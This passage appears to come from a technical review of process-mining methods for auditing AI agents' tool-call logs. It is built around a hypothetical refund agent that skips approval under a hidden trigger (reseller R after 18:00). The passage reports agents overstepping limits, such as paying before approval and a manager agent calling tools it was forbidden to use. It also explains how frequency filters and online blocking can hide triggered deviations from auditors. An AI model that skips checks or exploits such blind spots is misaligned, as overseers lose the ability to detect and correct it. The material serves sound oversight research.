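Sometimes several alignments tie for the lowest cost. For example, an agent may pay first and get approval afterwards. One alignment has a model move on "get approval" before the payment and a log move on the late approval. Another has a log move on the early payment and a model move where a payment should have followed the approval. Both have a cost of 2, but the first gives the label "approval missing" and the second gives "payment missing", even though the payment is in the log.

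*Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) gives an example from a loan process in which a single missing activity in a parallel block leads to four optimal alignments. The paper adds tie-breaking rules so that the same input always gives the same result. This makes the labels consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the software always chose the second alignment above, an analyst who counted model moves on "get approval" would miss every late approval.

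Raising the cost of moves on "pay refund" can help, since the bank's records confirm that the payment took place. If each of those moves costs 3, the first alignment costs 2 and the second costs 6, so the software will choose the first, which shows a missing approval. Raising the cost of a model move on "get approval" because a missing approval is serious makes things worse. If that move costs 5, the first alignment costs 6 and the second still costs 2, so the software will choose the second, which doesn't show a missing approval.

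Unfinished cases need prefix alignments. Raun and Awad (2022), in *I Will Survive*, explain that an ordinary alignment overstates the deviation of a case that is still running, because the missing steps may still happen. If someone had exported the refund log at 18:45, case 4712 would have been waiting for approval with three steps done, and an ordinary alignment would have counted the other three as missing. A prefix alignment doesn't require the model to reach its end, so the cost would be 0. The difference matters for the refund rule in particular, because using ordinary alignments on a daily 18:45 export would create false "approval missing" labels mainly among late requests.

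### Alignments that also weigh data

A policy often permits a step only under some condition. In the version of the net with a silent "skip" transition past the approval, a guard allows the skip only for amounts below €20. Case 4711 was for €140 and had no approval. A method that aligns the steps first and looks at the data afterwards uses the skip, at a cost of 0. When it then checks the guard, it reports a problem with the amount. But the amount was right, and the missing approval doesn't appear in the alignment. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) warns that methods of this kind can miss important deviations.

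A data-aware alignment combines the penalties for both kinds of mismatch. If the penalty is 3 for a wrong amount and 1 for a missing approval, the explanation of case 4711 with the lowest penalty is that the approval is missing. *CoCoMoT* (Felli, Gianola and colleagues, 2021) computes such alignments by translating the trace, the net and its guards into logical formulas with numbers and giving these to a general-purpose solver.

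*Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022) takes a similar approach to logs whose records are uncertain. The solver searches for the combination of trace version and alignment with the lowest cost. If a clock error could have reversed the approval and the payment in case 4712, one of the two orders still fits the model, so the lowest cost is 0. Case 4711 has no approval, so its cost is at least 1 in any order. An analyst who keeps only the cases with a lowest cost above 0 avoids blaming the agent for clock errors, but misses some payments that really did come a few seconds too early.

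None of these methods can discover the rule about reseller R, because the guards in the model are the official ones and the alignment only shows which cases break them.

### How hard alignments are to compute

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) establishes how hard it is to compute alignments for many kinds of model. The problem is PSPACE-complete for safe and sound workflow nets, which have one start and one end, never hold more than one token in any place, and allow every case to finish properly and every step to occur. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that no fast algorithm exists for them.

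The problem is easier, but still NP-complete, for process trees, which consist of nested blocks for sequence, choice, parallel steps and loops. It can be solved in polynomial time if every activity appears only once in the tree. This is another reason to give different names to the two uses of `send_email`, asking for approval and notifying the customer.

Alignments are hard to compute mainly when steps can run in parallel. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that computing them takes only polynomial time when the number of tokens has a fixed limit, as in the refund net, which has a single token. But a block of 20 steps that can happen in any order has over a million states, because each step may or may not be done yet. These are worst-case results, and software may handle many large models well in practice. Computing alignments should be manageable for an agent with a mostly sequential procedure,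 but it may be difficult for a team of agents working in parallel.

### Rule checking with DECLARE

Instead of a full model, the analyst can write down only the rules that matter. DECLARE is a language with ready-made templates for such rules, and everything that no rule forbids is allowed. Three rules for the refund agent could be:

| Rule | Meaning | Case 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(get approval, pay refund) | A payment needs an earlier approval | Violated |
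| Response(pay refund, notify customer) | A notification follows every payment | Satisfied |
| AtMostOne(pay refund) | There is at most one payment | Satisfied |

Each template stands for a formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for statements about what happens before or after what in a sequence that ends. With G for "at every position", F for "here or later" and O for "here or earlier", the first two rules are:

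```
G (pay refund → O get approval)
G (pay refund → F notify customer)
```

The first formula is false for case 4711 because only the fourth of the five positions is a payment, and neither it nor any earlier position is an approval. Software checks a formula by translating it into a small state machine. The machine for the first formula starts in a state meaning "no approval yet". An approval moves it to a state where the formula can no longer be violated, and a payment before any approval moves it to a state where the formula can no longer be satisfied. In case 4711 the second move happens at 18:42:21, so the analyst gets the time of the violation as well as the label.

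Similar templates can give different results on the same case. Precedence is satisfied if one approval comes before two payments. If each payment needs its own approval, the analyst should use AlternatePrecedence, which requires a new approval between payments. RespondedExistence only requires that a case with a payment also contains an approval, so an approval after the payment would satisfy it.

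A rule can also hold simply because nothing triggered it. If the agent refuses a refund, there is no payment, so Precedence holds automatically. If half the requests were refused, dividing the violations by all cases would halve the apparent violation rate. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook therefore distinguishes a rule's activation, here a payment, from its target, here the earlier approval. The right denominator is the number of cases with an activation.

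Rules that look harmless separately can also conflict when combined. In one of the handbook's examples, one rule requires every *a* to be followed later by a *b*, and another requires every *b* to be followed later by an *a*. Any case that contains either activity must break one of the rules by the time it ends. If someone wrote such a pair for payments and notifications, every paid refund would be a deviation. Combining the state machines of all the rules reveals this conflict before anyone checks a trace.

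Rule checking also has a fitness score, usually the share of rules that hold. Case 4711 satisfies two of three rules and scores 0.67, but the analyst could raise the score to 0.9 by adding seven rules that the case satisfies, so the individual violations are more informative than the score.

### How often agents break ordinary procedures

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapted this kind of rule to agents. Their language has temporal operators like those above, plus conditions on a tool's arguments, results and number of calls. It can also apply a rule to every value of a given kind in the trace. For example, a rule could require every refund number in a payment to have an approval with the same number. This would catch the conversation with two refunds and only one approval.

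The language's `Before` condition compares the first occurrence of each tool and is false if either tool was never called. A refused refund would therefore fail `Before(get_approval, pay_refund)`, although it satisfies the similar-looking Precedence rule in DECLARE. The analyst would have to restrict the condition to cases with a payment.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

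compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six weighted layers: the choice of branch (weight 2), arguments taken from the prompt (1.5), the order of the whole sequence (4), the order of pairs of calls (3), the number of calls (3) and exact arguments, including computed values (1). Exact arguments have the lowest weight, so an agent that follows the steps correctly but makes an early arithmetic mistake loses relatively little.

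The benchmark has 12 templates for procedures with loops, branches and lists. In one of them, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and passes the results to a third tool that adds them up. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so general knowledge is no help. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models each did 360 runs without any intervention, and another 360 under each of two kinds of online check:

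| Model | Compliance, no online check | Block and warn | Soft block | Sequence rule satisfied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
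| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

The last two columns are for runs without online checks. The order of the whole sequence was the weakest layer for every model. Rules on the number of calls held at least 86% of the time, so the agents mostly made the right calls but not in the prescribed order. The most striking case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave correct answers 94% of the time but had the right sequence in only 15% of checks. Sequence scores are low partly because one misplaced call in fifty breaks the rule. Elkoussy and Perez also observed agents sending several calls at once when the procedure required them one after another.

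An online check tests each call before the tool runs. It works only for rules that a partial trace can break. A payment without approval permanently breaks Precedence, so the software can block it. A missing notification might still come, so the software can't judge that rule until the case ends. Under "block and warn", the software blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of the seven models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. Under "soft block", the run ends after repeated violations of the same rule. The average was 0.75, and three models did worse than with no check, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended.

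Online checks can hide a trigger from later analysis. If the software blocks the payment in case 4711, and the agent then gets approval and pays, the finished trace conforms to the workflow. The log should therefore record each blocked call as a separate event. Otherwise, the more attempts the check blocks, the less evidence the log will contain that the agent tries to skip approval for reseller R after 18:00.

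The results also suggest how many ordinary deviations could surround a triggered one. In the refund log, the agent skips approval in 1% of ordinary cases, and the 90 triggered skips are almost half of all 189. If the agent instead got the sequence wrong in 31% of ordinary cases, about the failure rate of the best model on the sequence rule, there would be about 3,070 ordinary deviations, and the 90 triggered ones would make up less than 3% of the total. The deviation rate under the trigger would be about three times the ordinary rate, down from 90 times. The benchmark's procedures are artificial and some are very long, so 31% is a poor forecast for a six-step refund. But the comparison is a good reason to label each type of deviation separately, because the triggered skips all lack an approval, while most of the 3,070 might be harmless changes of order elsewhere.

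### From a written policy to a checkable workflow

Elkoussy and Perez generated their rules automatically from correct runs, but for a real workflow, experts would have to write them. Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026), in *COVENANT*, try to start from the written policy instead. Their system splits the document into pieces, and a language model labels each piece and extracts the actions and conditions. Ordinary software then assembles these into a tree, which it converts into a graph of steps and decisions. While the agent works, a controller gives it one step at a time, checks the result against the instructions and moves on only if it passes.

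The test used 120 cases from three existing benchmarks, including customer service for an airline and a shop. Each of five agent programs ran with each of five models, with and without the system, for 3,000 pairs of runs. The system raised the share of successful runs from 43.2% to 73.1%, and success rose in all 25 combinations of program and model. The share of runs that failed because the agent departed from the workflow fell from 51.0% to 22.6%. In the best combination, success rose from 50.0% to 83.3% and such failures fell from 42.5% to 15.8%. With the system, the average run made 26% more model calls and took about two and a half times as long.

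These figures leave out deviations in runs that passed the benchmark's own test, because a language model looked for departures from the workflow only in failed runs. If an agent skipped a step and still reached the right result, the run counted as a success. Case 4711 could easily be such a run under a test that checked only the outcome.

The system lowered success on the airline cases by 4 points. In one case, the agent had to cancel every reservation that met certain conditions. Under the controller, it often cancelled one and stopped, because the compiled workflow didn't explicitly include the repetition. Conformance checking against that workflow could flag two cancellations as superfluous in a trace that correctly cancelled three reservations, and find no deviation in a trace that stopped after one. Wang, Zheng and Wei prove that converting the tree into the graph neither adds nor loses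 any path, but they can't guarantee that the language model extracted the right tree. *MANTRA* has a language model write a formal model of the policy independently of the compliance checks, so the two can be compared. A person who knows the policy still needs to read the result.

In a separate test with a single agent, Wang, Zheng and Wei varied the number of successive decisions in a workflow. The agent took the right path in 80% of cases with two decisions and in 25% with ten. Each level had only 20 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a refund policy with many exceptions probably produces many more ordinary deviations than one with few.

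### Vague policies and permitted harm

Suppose the refund policy requires approval only for "large" refunds. The agent treats anything under €20 as small, but the analyst writes a rule that requires approval for every refund. If 500 refunds were under €20, the check produces 500 false deviations. These meet the definition of a condition-triggered deviation because they happen whenever the amount is small and hardly ever otherwise. A method that looks for hidden rules would easily find this pattern, which exists only because the agent and the analyst interpret "large" differently.

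According to van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, a deviation is a reason to repair the model if the analyst trusts the log more, and a reason to repair the log if the analyst trusts the model more. A deviation is evidence about the agent only if both the log and the model are reasonably reliable. Before searching for triggers, it makes sense to ask the policy's owners whether a few cases with each label are really violations.

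Conversely, an agent can do harm without leaving the permitted steps. If the refund agent gets approval and then pays the money into the wrong account, it has followed the permitted sequence, so the alignment finds no deviation. The COVENANT results suggest that such errors are common. Without COVENANT, 12.9% of runs failed because the agent took a wrong path, but 38.1% failed because it carried out an appropriate step incorrectly, for example by making up a passenger's date of birth. Checking only the order of steps would miss most of the second group.

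A data-aware model can catch a payment to the wrong account if someone has thought to add the rule that the money must go to the account on the order, and if the log contains both account numbers. The handbook describes a bank manager who opens a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity. No step of the loan process takes place, so the event log contains nothing, and the manager is authorised to read applications, so the access log looks normal too. One has to combine the two logs to see that the access belonged to no case the manager was working on. A refund agent with access to all orders could similarly open an order unrelated to any refund it was handling.

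## Mapping what the agent does by process discovery

Conformance checking compares cases with a workflow that may be incomplete. Suppose 600 customers forget to give an order number and the agent writes to ask for it. Nobody would object, but the six-step net has no such step, so all 600 cases count as deviations. Process discovery builds a model from the log alone, and that model would show asking for the order number as a common path. The analyst could then add this path to the workflow before checking conformance.

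An agent may also deviate by using a step that nobody thought to regulate. If the refund agent has a tool for issuing store credit, it could give a customer €140 in credit without approval. This would not break the rule that every payment needs an earlier approval, because there is no payment. An alignment would find three mismatches (an unexpected credit, a missing approval and a missing payment), but only for that one case. A discovered model can show how often the agent issues credit and which steps usually come before and after.

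### The directly-follows graph

The simplest map of a log is a directly-follows graph. It has a node for each activity, and an edge from one activity to another if the second comes immediately after the first in at least one case. The refund log gives six edges:

| From | To | Times |
|---|---|---|
| read request | look up order | 10,000 |
| look up order | check policy | 10,000 |
| check policy | get approval | 9,811 |
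| check policy | pay refund | 189 |
| get approval | pay refund | 9,811 |
| pay refund | notify customer | 10,000 |

The fourth row is the bypass around the approval step.

The graph is easy to misread, though. Augusto, Conforti and colleagues (2017) point out in their review of discovery methods, *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs*, that it has no execution semantics. For example, "Pay refund" has two incoming edges, but the graph doesn't show whether a payment has to wait for both earlier steps or only one. Two of the commercial tools they looked at, Disco and Minit, could produce only this kind of graph.

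Each edge also describes only two neighbouring steps. If the agent skips the order lookup in some cases and the approval in others, the graph contains a path that skips both, even if no case took it. Steps that can happen in either order look like a loop. If the agent sometimes notifies the customer before updating the accounts and sometimes afterwards, the graph has edges in both directions between these steps.

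### The heuristics miner

According to *Identifying the Key Attributes in an Unlabeled Event Log* (2023), Cook and Wolf proposed the first discovery algorithm in 1995, and van der Aalst's Alpha miner, which uses Petri nets, followed in 2002. The heuristics miner extends the Alpha miner to noisy logs by taking frequencies into account. Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros, in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm*, base it on a dependency measure. If |a > b| is the number of times that b directly follows a, the measure is

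dependency(a, b) = (|a > b| − |b > a|) / (|a > b| + |b > a| + 1)

The value is close to 1 if b often follows a and a hardly ever follows b. It is 0 if both orders are equally common, as with two independent steps. The 1 in the denominator lowers the value when there are few observations, so a single occurrence gives 0.5 and ten give 0.91. The miner keeps the dependencies above a threshold the analyst chooses. It then uses a second measure to determine whether the steps after a branching point are alternatives or run in parallel.

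The dependency from "check policy" to "pay refund" is 189/190, or 0.995, and from "check policy" to "get approval" it is 0.9999. A threshold of 0.9 keeps both, so the ordinary dependency measure doesn't remove the bypass, even though it is rare. The measure mostly reflects whether two steps occur in a consistent order, and depends on frequency only when the counts are very small. If the trigger had led to five skips and the log had no chance skips, the dependency would be 0.83, and the miner would drop the bypass.

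Another weakness, specific to the heuristics miner, is that its models are often unsound, meaning that some steps can never occur or some cases can't finish. Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, in *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour*, ran it on 12 real logs with a two-hour limit. It finished on 11, and none of the resulting models was sound. Some had deadlocks, in which a case gets stuck partway, and these can make conformance checking difficult or impossible.

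### The inductive miner

The inductive miner always produces a sound model because it builds the model as a process tree. The leaves of the tree are activities, and the other nodes are operators: sequence (→), choice (×), parallel (∧) and loop (↺).

The miner starts from the directly-follows graph and looks for a cut, which is a way of dividing the activities into groups so that the edges between the groups fit one operator:

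- For a sequence, all edges between groups run from earlier groups to later ones.
- For a choice, there are no edges between the groups.
- For parallel groups, edges run in both directions between them.
- For a loop, edges lead from the end of the main group to a "redo" group and from there back to the start.

When the miner finds a cut, it splits every trace along that cut, which gives a smaller log for each group. It then repeats the search on each smaller log until only single activities remain. If it finds no cut, it returns a "flower model" for that part of the log, which allows its activities in any order and any number of times.

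In the refund log all six edges run forward, so the miner finds a sequence of six groups. Five of the smaller logs contain their activity once per case. The log for "get approval" contains 9,811 traces with one event and 189 empty traces. The miner represents this as a choice between the approval and a silent step:

```
→( read request, look up order, check policy,
   ×( skip, get approval ),
   pay refund, notify customer )
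```

To make the official net describe what the agent actually does, an analyst would have to add this same choice at p3 by hand. The tree doesn't show why the agent skips the step, but it does show where the agent has two options, and decision mining can start there.

However, the tree can't serve as the standard for conformance checking, because it permits the skip and all 10,000 cases would conform to it. The analyst still has to decide which discovered paths are acceptable.

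### How a frequency filter removes the bypass

Real logs contain many rare paths, and a model that includes all of them is hard to read, so Leemans and colleagues added filters to the inductive miner, with a threshold k between 0 and 1. One filter removes an edge if its count is less than k times that of the most frequent edge leaving the same activity. The miner uses this filter only where it would otherwise find no cut and return a flower model. Another filter ignores empty traces if their share of the traces in the smaller log is too low relative to k.

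In the refund log, the direct step from policy check to payment occurs in 189 of 10,000 cases, or 1.89%. The miner finds a cut without using the edge filter. But the 189 empty traces make up 1.89% of the smaller log for "get approval", so the filter on empty traces would remove the bypass at a threshold of 0.02. Augusto and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.05 to find the best setting for each log, so even their lowest nonzero setting would have removed the bypass.

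The filtered tree is then exactly the official workflow. An analyst who sees only this tree would conclude that the agent always gets approval, although it skips approval in 90% of the cases that meet the trigger. To stay in the tree at a threshold of 0.05, the bypass would have to occur in about 500 of the 10,000 cases, which would require the group that meets both conditions to grow from 100 cases to about 450.

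Process discovery can also leave entire activities out of the model. In a log of building permits with 44 activities, Leemans and colleagues found that the filtered inductive miner omitted 2 activities, while the evolutionary tree miner, a genetic algorithm that improves process trees by trial and error, omitted 23. If the refund agent issued store credit in only a few cases, the model could omit the credit step too.

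Turning the filter off works for the refund log, which has only two distinct sequences, but it works much less well for messier logs. On the 12 real logs, the unfiltered inductive miner produced models that could reproduce every trace but also permitted so much other behaviour that they were of little use as maps. *Data-driven Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2017) warns that rare paths may matter, and uses data about the cases to keep some of them. A simpler precaution is to list the distinct sequences with their counts and read the rare ones before filtering anything.

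### Precision, generalisation and simplicity

On its own, fitness is a poor guide to the quality of a discovered model, because a flower model for the whole log has perfect fitness and contains no information about the order of steps. Researchers therefore use three further measures:

- *Precision* is high if the model permits little beyond what occurs in the log. A model that permits only traces from the log has a precision of 1.
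- *Generalisation* is high if the model also permits traces that the process can produce but that are not yet in the log. Augusto and colleagues divide the log into three parts, build a model from two of them, and measure its fitness on the third. They do this three times and take the average.
- *Simplicity* is a matter of how easy the model is to read. Common measures are the number of nodes and the amount of branching.

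Augusto and colleagues combine fitness and precision in an F-score, which is low if either of them is low:

F = 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision)

Two extreme models show the need for several measures. Leemans and colleagues measured the precision of flower models at between 0.002 and 0.051. A model that lists the traces in the log had a precision of 1, but its generalisation was at most 0.05 on the logs where they could measure it.

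These measures are nearly useless for deciding whether to keep the bypass in the refund model. With the bypass, fitness and precision are both 1, because the model permits two sequences and both occur. Without it, precision is still 1 and fitness is 0.998, so the F-score falls only from 1 to 0.999. The filtered model is also simpler, so an analyst who weighs simplicity against accuracy could reasonably choose it and miss the trigger.

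### What the benchmarks found

Augusto and colleagues identified 35 discovery methods published since 2011 and tested seven on 24 real logs, half of them public and half from companies. No method was best on every measure. The inductive miner had a fitness above 0.90 on 20 logs, but often at the expense of precision. The evolutionary tree miner was often the most precise, and ran into the four-hour time limit on 22 logs. The split miner, which filters the directly-follows graph and then works out which branches are choices and which are parallel, had the highest F-score on about three quarters of the logs and was the fastest on 23. Two of the logs give an idea of how much the results differ:

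| Log | Method | Fitness | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits (975 cases, 74 activities) | Inductive miner | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| | Evolutionary tree miner | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| | Split miner | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Company log (787,657 cases, 8 activities) | Inductive miner | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| | Evolutionary tree miner | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| | Split miner | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

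Because the model's precision is only 0.18, a path in it is weak evidence that any case took that path. The model also fails to reproduce much of what did happen, with a fitness of 0.57, so it could easily omit a rare deviation.

The hardest log had 310 activities and cases with up to 804 events. Only the evolutionary tree miner produced a model of it that could be scored, with a fitness of 0.10. Augusto and colleagues also removed infrequent behaviour from seven of the public logs before the test, because otherwise every method's F-score was near zero or impossible to compute. This was sensible for comparing algorithms, but it would remove the rare deviations that someone auditing an agent wants to find.

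Maldonado, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *SHAining on Process Mining*, tested three methods on more than 22,000 synthetic logs with widely varying characteristics. With a limit of five minutes per log, the split miner produced a usable model for 76% of them, a miner based on integer linear programming for 59%, and the inductive miner, which mostly ran out of time, for 39%. How unevenly the cases are distributed over distinct sequences was one of the characteristics that most influenced the results. The refund log is extremely uneven, since 98% of its cases share one sequence.

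The most recent large comparison is the 2025 edition of ICPM's *Process Discovery Contest*, with 288 synthetic training logs of 1,000 traces each. For each log, the discovered model is used to classify pairs of new traces by whether the first trace fits the process better than the second, which is true for half of the pairs. The score combines the accuracy on both halves. The winner, Pyrrhus, scored 91.8% and took about six seconds per log. A directly-follows graph scored 49.5%, and a model that only lists the training traces scored 84.0%. The contest uses synthetic logs and a different score, so its results don't replace Augusto and colleagues' figures for real logs.

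A discovery algorithm that ignores noise can also miss triggered deviations. In a third of the contest's training logs, the organisers altered one event in 20% of the traces, deleting it in 40% of those traces. About 8% of the traces in these logs therefore lack a step at random, and a good discovery algorithm should ignore the gap. A missing approval in 1.89% of refund cases looks just like this noise. Another third of the logs has no noise but comes with 20 traces marked as correct and 20 marked as incorrect. An analyst who has already confirmed some deviations could use a method that learns from such examples.

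### IBM's calculator agents

Fournier and colleagues at IBM Research applied process discovery to a team of three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. A decomposer was supposed to break a formula into steps, a calculator to work them out with arithmetic tools, and a manager to delegate. The researchers ran the team 290 times on 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. They recorded every tool call and built two maps, one with the heuristics miner and the other with a causal method that uses the times of activities to infer which calls depend on which.

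The heuristics map contained an uncommon path in which the calculator called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the formula has none. The logs showed that the language model had added parentheses around parts of the formula unprompted. The instructions allowed the calculator to use this tool, so a check for forbidden tools would not have flagged these runs. In the causal map, the researchers noticed that the manager had done arithmetic itself.

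They then wanted to know which branches in the map the developer had intended. They call a branching point a decision point if the instructions provide for the choice, and a variation point if it arises by accident. To test one branching point, they described it in a sentence: after the calculator divides, either the calculator or the manager does the addition. They gave this sentence and the team's full instructions to a language model (also Llama 3.3 70B) and asked whether the instructions contained or implied it.

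The language model identified an instruction to multiply first, then divide, then add and finally subtract. This implies that addition follows division, so it counted as support for a decision point. But the instruction doesn't specify which agent does the addition, and the model's answer included this limitation. The answer omitted another instruction, that the manager should not call tools. The developer therefore still had to work out that the switch between agents was accidental. Fournier and colleagues tried the method on only this branching point, so its accuracy is unknown.

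The map was still useful for fixing the problem. The researchers first gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it kept calling some. They then reworded the calculation task and the manager's description to forbid tool use more strictly, and a new map showed only the calculator calling tools. They also calculated how many runs one needs before trusting the proportions at a branching point.

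Running the same input many times is a good way to study random variation, but it can't reveal a trigger in the input. Suppose a tester gave the refund agent 290 copies of a request from reseller K at noon. The agent would skip approval about three times, and the map would show no sign of the rule about reseller R. With 290 copies of a request from R at 19:00, the agent would skip approval about 261 times, and the tester might conclude that it almost never gets approval. The tester has to vary the reseller and the hour to find the rule.

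Varying the input would not have been enough, because the method currently derives its rules at branching points from the order of steps alone and ignores the data, as Fournier and colleagues acknowledge. Its rules can express "after the policy check, the agent either gets approval or pays", but not "the agent pays directly if the reseller is R and the request arrived after 18:00".

### Fraunhofer's query-writing agent

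Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, in *COMPASS*, did vary the input. Their agent answers questions about companies in the semiconductor supply chain by writing queries for a database of 33,755 facts. It has three tools. "Search" finds the identifier of a company or other item, "describe" lists the facts about it, and "query" runs a query on the whole database. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B with the randomness setting at zero, but still wrote different queries when asked the same question again.

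The researchers asked 69 questions ten times each, which gave 690 traces per round. At the end of each run, the agent judged whether it had succeeded. In the runs it judged unsuccessful, it more often went from a search to a query without looking at the facts first (14%, against 9% in those it judged successful). It then tended to switch back and forth between searching and guessing at a new query. The researchers also noticed that the software stopped the agent after ten cycles, a limit missing from its prompt.

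They added the limit to the prompt, along with the actions the agent could take at each stage of its early exploration. In a second round of 690 runs, premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. The average spread of results between runs of the same question fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but it fell for only 24 of the 69 questions. The share of runs that the agent judged successful fell from 69% to 65%.

For the next revision, they divided the runs by the agent's own verdict and by whether the results nearly matched those of a reference query. Runs that alternated between exploring the database and querying it tended to have better results, so they added advice to work in this way. They measured the results with an F1 score, which is 1 if the agent's query returns exactly the same results as the reference query. The questions are grouped by how many links between facts the agent has to follow:

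| Links to follow | Original prompt | With restricted actions | With alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Both revisions raised the scores on questions with one to three links and lowered them on the hardest questions. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that fixed steps make the agent more reliable but also more rigid. They report no test of whether chance could explain the differences, many of which are only a few hundredths.

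The comparison of failed and successful runs is also weak evidence that premature queries cause failure, because a hard question could make the agent more likely both to guess and to fail. The revised prompt is a better test, since the researchers changed the behaviour deliberately, but they added information about the ten-cycle limit at the same time. Because the agent judged its own success, some "successful" runs may also have returned wrong answers.

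Dorsch and colleagues grouped the runs by outcome, not by question, so their analysis doesn't show whether something in the question triggers the premature queries. If the original 10% is a share of runs, it could mean that the agent guesses occasionally on every question, or that it guesses almost every time on seven of the 69 and hardly ever on the rest. The overall map would look the same in both cases. With ten runs per question, one could distinguish them by counting the premature queries for each question and, if seven stand out, look for what those seven have in common.

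## Learning the condition behind a choice by decision mining

If Dorsch and colleagues' agent guessed on only seven of the 69 questions, decision mining could automate the search for what those seven have in common. In the refund process, the choice that needs explaining comes after the policy check.

### The basic procedure

Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Decision Mining in ProM*, introduced the method in 2006, together with a plug-in for the open-source process mining toolkit ProM. Their example is an insurance company that registers each claim and then carries out either a full check or a shorter check of the policy. The procedure has five steps:

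1. Find a decision point, which in a Petri net is a place with more than one outgoing arrow.
2. For each case that reached it, make a table row with the attribute values recorded up to then, here the amount, the customer and the type of policy.
3. Add the branch that the case took as the last column.
4. Train a decision tree to predict the last column from the others.
5. Read each path from the top of the tree to a leaf as a condition, joining the tests on the path with "and". If several leaves predict the same branch, join their paths with "or".

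In the example, the company does a full check if the amount is over 500 and the policy is "normal". It does the shorter check if the amount is 500 or less or the policy is "premium". These two conditions are the guards of the branches.

De Leoni and Mannhardt explain in *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* that decision mining needs a learning algorithm that produces rules people can read. Algorithms that don't produce such rules might predict the branch just as well. Most methods use C4.5, a tree-learning algorithm that can handle numbers, categories, missing values and some wrong decisions. Rozinat and van der Aalst demonstrated the procedure on the insurance example but reported no accuracy figures.

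### Turning a deviation into a choice

The official workflow has no option to skip approval. Only one arrow leaves p3 in the six-step net, so p3 is not a decision point, and decision mining cannot learn a condition for the skip there.

The analyst can add the skip to the model as a branch, either by hand or by taking it from the unfiltered inductive miner's process tree. Or they can keep the official model and train the decision tree on the labels from conformance checking, so that the last column contains "approval missing: yes" or "no". Rozinat and van der Aalst's longer report, *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, suggests looking for attributes that correlate with whether a case complies with a model.

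Modelling the deviation as a branch and labelling the cases give the same 10,000 rows for the refund log. A branch shows when the choice happens and therefore which attributes were available. A label only shows whether the case deviated, so the analyst has to choose the cut-off separately, for both conforming and deviating cases. Labels are more convenient for deviations that are awkward to draw as a branch, such as a second payment.

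The original method could not have used the added branch, though. It identifies a branch by its first logged activity. The skip is silent, so the method would look ahead for the next recorded activity. But it stops wherever branches merge, because a later activity could follow from any of them. In the refund net, the two branches merge at p4, immediately after the skip, so the method would discard the skip branch and keep only "get approval". Rozinat and van der Aalst recognised this limitation and noted that the method could identify such a branch if it could also use the absence of an event.

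De Leoni and van der Aalst removed this limitation in 2013 by aligning each trace with the model before building the table. As de Leoni and Mannhardt describe it, the method includes every step of the aligned model run, even those missing from the log. The alignment of case 4711 with the enlarged net includes the silent skip, so the case becomes an example of skipping. Case 4712 becomes an example of getting approval.

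Aligning the traces also prevents errors from old attribute values. In de Leoni and Mannhardt's loan example, a bank verifies an applicant again each time it renegotiates a loan. If the bank forgets once, a simple method would use the previous result, although that result played no part in the new decision. The alignment shows that a verification is missing, and their method marks its result as unknown. Similarly, if a customer asks for two refunds in one conversation and the agent looks up only the first order, the first order's reseller shouldn't appear in the row for the second refund. Their method also ignores values from steps that occur where the model doesn't allow them.

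This repair can hide the deviations an auditor is looking for. Suppose the official model had a branch at p3 between getting approval and refusing the refund, but no skip. The alignment of case 4711 would contain a model move on "get approval", and the method would count the case as an example of getting approval. That is sensible if the records are incomplete, but here it would erase the deviation. To preserve it, the analyst has to include the skip in the model or use the conformance labels.

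The method also needs a model that fits the log well without permitting too much behavior. *Generating Time-Based Label Refinements to Discover More Precise Process Models* (2017) points out that if an analyst can discover only very permissive models, the right decision point may not be in the model. A filtered model of the refund log permits too little, because the filter removes the bypass and the decision point with it.

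### Information gain in the refund log

A decision tree is built from the top by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the branches. The usual measure is information gain, which is based on entropy. If a share p of the cases skip approval, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if all cases take the same branch and 1 if they divide equally between two branches. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the two groups after it.

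In the whole refund log, p is 0.0189 and the entropy is 0.135. Testing for reseller R gives a group of 1,000 cases with a skip rate of 9.9% and an entropy of 0.466, and a group of 9,000 with a skip rate of 1% and an entropy of 0.081. The gain is

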